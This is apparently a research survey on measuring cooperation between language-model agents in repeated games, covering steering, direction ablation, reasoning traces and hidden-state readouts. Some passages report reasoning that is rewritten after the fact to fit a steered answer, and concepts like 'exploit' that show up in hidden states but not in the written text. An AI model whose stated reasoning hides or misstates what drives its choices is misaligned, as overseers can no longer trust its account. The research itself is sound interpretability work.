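Suppose a network plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Its partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating (C) in the first round and then copying the network's previous move. The network normally cooperates in every round. A researcher forces it to defect (D) in round 1 and doesn't intervene again.

| Measurement | Network's moves | Partner's moves | Network's points | Partner's points |
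|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | C, C, C | C, C, C | 9 | 9 |
| Open-loop | D, C, C | C, C, C | 11 | 6 |
| Closed-loop, network always returns to cooperation | D, C, C | C, D, C | 8 | 8 |
| Closed-loop, network copies the partner's last move | D, C, D | C, D, C | 10 | 5 |

In the open-loop row, the prompts for rounds 2 and 3 still contain a history of mutual cooperation, so the partner never retaliates and defecting appears to gain the network two points. In the third row, defecting costs the network a point. In the last row, the two players take turns defecting throughout the game. The network is ahead after three rounds only because the third is its turn to defect. After four rounds it has 10 points, compared with 12 if both players had always cooperated.

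Which closed-loop row applies depends on how the network responds to a partner that has just defected, which researchers can't learn from a measurement in round 1. They could test the network on every possible history, but by the tenth round there are 4⁹ = 262,144 of them, so it is easier to let the game run.

Small effects can also build up. If an intervention gives a network a 5% chance of defecting each round, an open-loop test will show almost no effect. But against a partner that never cooperates again after a defection, the chance that cooperation lasts 50 rounds is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ran their clamping experiments open-loop, although in their games between different models, a single defecting model was enough to end cooperation.

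### Messages and switching in 19,200 pairs

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) used both kinds of measurement in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. Economists use "cheap talk" to mean messages that are free to send and not binding. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2) each played ten-round games against a copy of itself. In half of the games, the two agents exchanged one-sentence messages before each choice.

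Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, the models played Snowdrift (T > R > S > P), in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, and Harmony (R > S > T > P), in which cooperating is better whatever the other player does. The cooperative action was labelled A and the other B. There were six framings, such as business or friendship, and 100 pairs of agents for each combination of conditions, for a total of 19,200 pairs.

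Lorè and colleagues measured the switching rate, the share of the nine transitions between rounds in which an agent changed its action. On average, it fell from 63.8% without messages to 18.9% with them. Across 96 combinations of model, game and framing, messages significantly reduced switching in 71 and increased it in five. Those five all had a social or team framing.

Without messages, Qwen switched moves 94.4% of the time and Granite 91.7%. An agent that chose A with a fixed probability p in every round would switch at a rate of 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. The rates were so high because most of the agents alternated strictly between A and B, even in Harmony, where B is always worse. In Harmony and Snowdrift, when both agents in a pair alternated, they usually chose the same move in each round. Two tit-for-tat players can't produce this pattern, since they either repeat the same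 move or take turns defecting.

Lorè and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that the models may simply avoid repeating the letter they produced last. If so, much of the switching that messages prevented had little to do with strategy.

They also ran an open-loop version. They took 38,400 decisions from games with messages, kept the earlier history fixed, and changed or deleted only the latest message. If p_t is the probability of choosing A in round t, the expected switching between two rounds is

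p_t(1 − p_{t+1}) + (1 − p_t)p_{t+1}

The table compares the two measurements, averaged over all games and framings.

| Model | Closed-loop: reduction in switching from messages (points) | Open-loop: reduction from the partner's latest message (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 83.2 | 12.9 |
| Granite | 73.5 | −0.8 |
| Gemma | 14.5 | −0.4 |
| Falcon | 8.3 | 4.4 |

Messages cut Granite's switching by 73.5 points over whole games but had no stabilising effect in the open-loop test. The two results don't measure quite the same thing, because the fixed histories in the open-loop test still contain the earlier messages and the steady play that went with them. Even so, Granite's stability must come mostly from what accumulates over the rounds. In Qwen, four unrelated sentences about things like the colour of the sky reduced expected switching by 7.4 points, more than half the reduction from a real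 message.

### Removing a direction throughout a game

Lorè and colleagues then looked for the effect inside Qwen and Falcon, using 60 Prisoner's Dilemma games per model, with 1,200 decisions. They used 780 of these decisions to build a direction and held out the other 420. They rewrote each of the 780 prompts in four ways, combining two possible last moves by the partner with two possible messages. One message announced that the partner would aim for the mutually beneficial outcome, and the other that it would aim for its own highest score. At each layer tested, the direction is the difference between the average activations for the two messages, scaled to length 1. Both averages include equal numbers of prompts with cooperating and defecting partners, so the difference can't simply reflect the partner's last move. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's new directions lacked this balance. In a steering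 test on 150 of the held-out decisions, from about layer 18 the direction pushed both models towards A more than a random direction did.

The closed-loop test used new ten-round games and applied projection ablation each time an agent chose an action, but not when it wrote messages. Each of the 60 games per layer was paired with a normal game that had the same framing and random seed. Removing the direction at layer 22 of Qwen's 28 layers raised switching from 6.0% to 70.0%. In Falcon, the largest increase was 58 percentage points, at layer 20. Removal at layer 18 or earlier caused no significant increase in either model.

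The average entropy of the ablated Qwen's choices was 0.125 nats, about what a 97% probability for one letter gives, so it was not choosing at random. It typically favoured one letter strongly in one round and the other letter in the next. This resembles Qwen's play in the Prisoner's Dilemma without messages, where it switched 85.2% of the time. Removing the direction may therefore cancel the effect of the messages.

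The study can't exclude the simpler possibility that alternating is Qwen's default and that many kinds of disturbance in its late layers might bring it back. Lorè and colleagues compared the direction with a random one only for steering and never removed a random direction during play. They therefore claim that the games are sensitive to this removal, but not that the effect is specific to this direction. Removing a few dozen random directions at layer 22 would show whether it is. The direction may also carry little more than a preference for the letter A, because the message about mutual benefit favours A and the study never swapped the labels.

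Switching measures persistence rather than cooperation, so an agent that always defects and one that always cooperates both score 0%. Cooperation probably did fall in Qwen. It chose A in 90.5% of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds with messages in the main experiment, whereas an agent that switches six times in ten rounds must choose each action at least three times. But an agent that alternates is no longer following a consistent policy, which is different from becoming competitive. The ablation also applied to every action choice by both players, so it is unclear how an intact partner would have responded.

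### When the model reasons before it acts

The models in these games answered with a single letter, but many current models write out their reasoning first. Reasoning can completely overturn a tendency, as it did for Llama-3-70B in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Evidence is mixed on whether steering effects carry over to longer answers. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested published steering directions on multiple-choice questions and free-text answers. The direction for refusal greatly raised the score of the refusing option without making refusals more common in free text. The direction for sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, showed the opposite pattern.

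In other cases the effect survives, and the reasoning changes to fit it. In an example from *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), steering a model during its reasoning flipped its final answer to a question about sport, and the model wrote that Lionel Messi plays basketball. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that steering could change whether a model decided to use an external tool, though not in every example. Steering with a direction from an unrelated task changed none of the decisions.

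The answer depends partly on when the model settles its decision. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model debate questions, and compared them with copies that got the same number of rounds but never saw each other's answers. Among the Qwen3.5-9B copies that changed their answer, 65.4% of those that had read the others already preferred their new answer before writing any reasoning, compared with 22.3% of those that had reflected alone. An intervention early in the reasoning would come too late for many of these decisions.

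In repeated games, the action seems to settle much later. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a version of Qwen2.5 trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, choose at random, tit-for-tat, and "grim", which cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and gave a 70% chance of another round.

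Researchers interrupted the model after each sentence of its reasoning and asked which type of opponent it faced and which action it would take. Its answer about the opponent stopped changing after a median of 29% of the reasoning against constant defectors and 88% against tit-for-tat. Its answer about the action settled only at about 98%. Changes in the model's belief about its opponent predicted later changes in its action better than changes in its action predicted later changes in its belief. This suggests that an early intervention on the action might be undone later in the reasoning, while one on the belief could have a lasting effect. But the order of these changes doesn't prove that one causes the other.

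Reasoning greatly improved play against every opponent except tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat, the average probability of cooperation, the best action, fell from 0.71 before reasoning to 0.35 after it. In 94.6% of the rounds in which the model ended up misidentifying this opponent, it had correctly identified tit-for-tat earlier in its reasoning.

Feedback between the players helps explain this failure. Each time the model defects, tit-for-tat defects back. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the visible history is identical to one against a constant defector, so the model's own moves have removed the evidence that would correct its belief. From the first ten rounds to the last ten, the average probability it assigned to tit-for-tat fell from 0.56 to 0.43, while its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. A single early defection could start this process, and a test with a fixed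 history would not show it.

### Removing sentences and reading hidden states

To find out which sentences matter, Tirapongprasert and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured how far the model's predictions for the later text shifted. If p(v) is the probability of token v at some position with the full text, and q(v) is its probability with one sentence missing, the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

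KL = sum over v of p(v) · ln(p(v) / q(v))

The divergence is 0 if the predictions are the same. If only two tokens are possible and the probability of the first falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the divergence is 0.23. The researchers averaged the divergence over the tokens of each later sentence. Nearby sentences always affect each other more, so they counted two sentences as linked only if this average was at least eight times the average for sentences the same distance apart.

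In one game against the opponent that always cooperated, removing the sentence that noted this cooperation shifted the predictions for later sentences in which the model decided what type of opponent it faced. Across the games, most reasoning included a review of the history, a hypothesis about the opponent and a calculation of payoffs.

This test is itself open-loop, because the later sentences stay as the model wrote them. The model doesn't continue reasoning from the shortened text, so the shift doesn't show whether its move would change. The move might often stay the same. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that removing or altering a single step of reasoning rarely had a meaningful effect on the answer, which it attributes to redundancy between the steps. A closed-loop version would let the model rewrite everything after the missing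 sentence and then play on.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for ideas that the model didn't write down. They used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. It works like the logit lens but first multiplies a layer's activation by a matrix of average gradients. The matrix estimates how a small change at that layer would affect the final layer at the same and later positions, so the readout covers words the model may produce later.

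At each position, the researchers recorded the 20 highest-scoring words and grouped the most frequent ones into seven families. The table shows how often each family appeared in a round's readout but not in the round's text.

| Family | Example words | Share of rounds in the readout only |
|---|---|---|
| Self as victim | vulnerable, sucker | 96.9% |
| Exploitation | exploit, exploited | 73.9% |
| Punishment | punish, retaliate | 70.6% |
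| Giving up | forever, permanent | 68.3% |
| Hedging | unlikely, stuck | 47.4% |
| Risk | betray, gamble | 46.8% |
| Reciprocity | mirror, forgive | 2.4% |

In a round against tit-for-tat, "exploit" appeared in the readout 605 tokens before the model first wrote it. Words about exploitation appeared in the readouts for 22.7% of text segments when the opponent always cooperated, but only 13.9% when it always defected and so could not be exploited. This difference makes it unlikely that the words are pure noise.

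The high percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because a text of 1,000 tokens provides 20,000 places for a word to appear at each layer, and the study reports no comparison with unrelated word families, such as words about weather. A model can also write about being exploited without using "sucker" or "vulnerable", so the absence of those words from its text doesn't mean that it concealed the idea.

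Most importantly, nobody intervened on these hidden states. Tirapongprasert and colleagues propose removing a family of concepts at the point where the model's belief settles. The method in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) could also be used. It copies an activation from a run with reasoning into a run where the same model must answer immediately. If an activation from just after the model identified tit-for-tat made the immediate answer more cooperative, that would show the activation carries information the model can use.

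### Are similar models better partners?

All these studies look inside one model at a time, or inside copies of the same one. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) examines whether two models cooperate better when they represent text in similar ways. It covers all 276 pairs of 23 open models, including each model paired with itself.

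To measure similarity, they ran both models on the same texts and used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the patterns of similarity among those texts in the two models' activations. It ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating or rescaling one model's activations doesn't affect it. The pairs then played four games:

- One player guesses the other's secret word from a one-word hint.
- Both contribute money to a shared pot, which grows by 30% and is split equally.
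- Both claim part of a dollar and get nothing if the claims add up to more than a dollar.
- Both try to name two thirds of the average of their two numbers.

Only the second is a social dilemma, since each dollar contributed returns just 65 cents to the giver. The researchers fitted

outcome_ij = α + β · CKA_ij + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

where u_i and v_j absorb how well models i and j do in general. The slope β was positive in all four games. In the guessing game, correct guesses were about 66% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar.

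The link remained after the researchers controlled for differences in general knowledge and, in a second analysis, for model family, tokeniser and size. In the second analysis, moving from the least to the most similar pair raised the outcome by 0.06, which is only 0.06 of a standard deviation if the outcomes were standardised as the text describes. In the number-guessing game, the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for how close the two players' choices were.

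Similarity in the first third of the layers predicted outcomes best. Potter and colleagues take this as a sign that shared understanding of words matters most, which is very different from a shared mechanism for cooperation. The evidence is also correlational. Two models trained on similar data might cooperate well because of that data, with similar activations as a by-product.

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they record two people's brains at once and find that the activity rises and falls together. Novembre and Iannetti (2021), in *Hyperscanning Alone Cannot Prove Causality. Multibrain Stimulation Can*, point out that two people who see and hear the same things will show similar activity anyway. They propose stimulating both brains, in step or out of step, and measuring the effect on the interaction. In one experiment they cite, pairs coordinated their finger tapping better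 when currents stimulated their motor areas in step. Markus and Shamay-Tsoory (2024), in *Hyperscanning*, suggest rewarding the coupling between the two brains directly by giving both people feedback on it.

The equivalent for language models would be to change the similarity itself. Adding the same steering vector to every activation wouldn't change the similarity measured at that layer, because CKA subtracts the average activation first. Researchers could instead retrain the early layers of model A in two ways, once to resemble model B and once to resemble model C, while keeping its solo performance unchanged. Each version would then play with both B and C. If similarity helps cooperation, each version should do better with the partner it resembles, whereas a version that did better with both partners would be a better player overall.

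### Intervening on one agent, both or neither

A similar design can test a component thought to support cooperation between two agents, A and B. The researcher runs complete games under four conditions: with the component removed from neither agent, only A, only B, or both. The results below are invented.

| Component removed from | A cooperates | B cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | 90% |
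| A only | 50% | 60% |
| B only | 60% | 50% |
| Both | 45% | 45% |

In the second row, B is intact, so its drop from 90% to 60% must come from what A did or wrote. For A, the two separate removals lower cooperation by 40 and 30 points. If the effects simply added up, removing the component from both would leave 20%, but the result is 45%. The difference is the interaction:

both − A only − B only + neither = 45 − 50 − 60 + 90 = 25 points

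A positive value like this would make sense if either agent's defection is enough to start a round of retaliation, since a second removal would then do little further damage. Lorè and colleagues compared only the first and last rows.

A replay condition separates A's own change from the effect of B's response. A plays without the component, while B's moves and messages come from the recording of the normal game. If A then cooperates in 75% of rounds, its own change accounts for 15 of the 40 points, and B's response for the other 25. Fixed partners are also useful because they respond in known ways. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) runs its Prisoner's Dilemma both against four fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, and between two live models.

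All conditions should use the same random numbers, so that chance doesn't create differences between them. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) and *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describe how to do this. The model picks the token with the highest value of

ln p(v) + g(v)

where g(v) is random noise from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution. This gives each token exactly its normal probability. Reusing the same noise in the second run means that the choice changes only if the intervention, or the altered history, has changed the probabilities enough.

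Starting both runs from the same seed does not guarantee that each decision gets the same noise in both. If the intervention makes one message longer, every later random draw may go to a different decision. Researchers can avoid this by assigning the noise separately to each agent, round and token position.

Each game should count as one observation, because its rounds depend on each other. The outcomes should include both agents' cooperation, payoffs and switching. The experiment should also run the same four conditions with random directions of equal length, and in a competitive game with the same actions.

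Finally, researchers can interrupt the loop inside a network by blocking its attention to the partner's messages. In the debates that Batra and colleagues studied, this removed nearly all the measured influence in two models. About a fifth remained in Qwen3.5-9B, where most layers carry information forward in a recurrent state that blocking attention doesn't reach.
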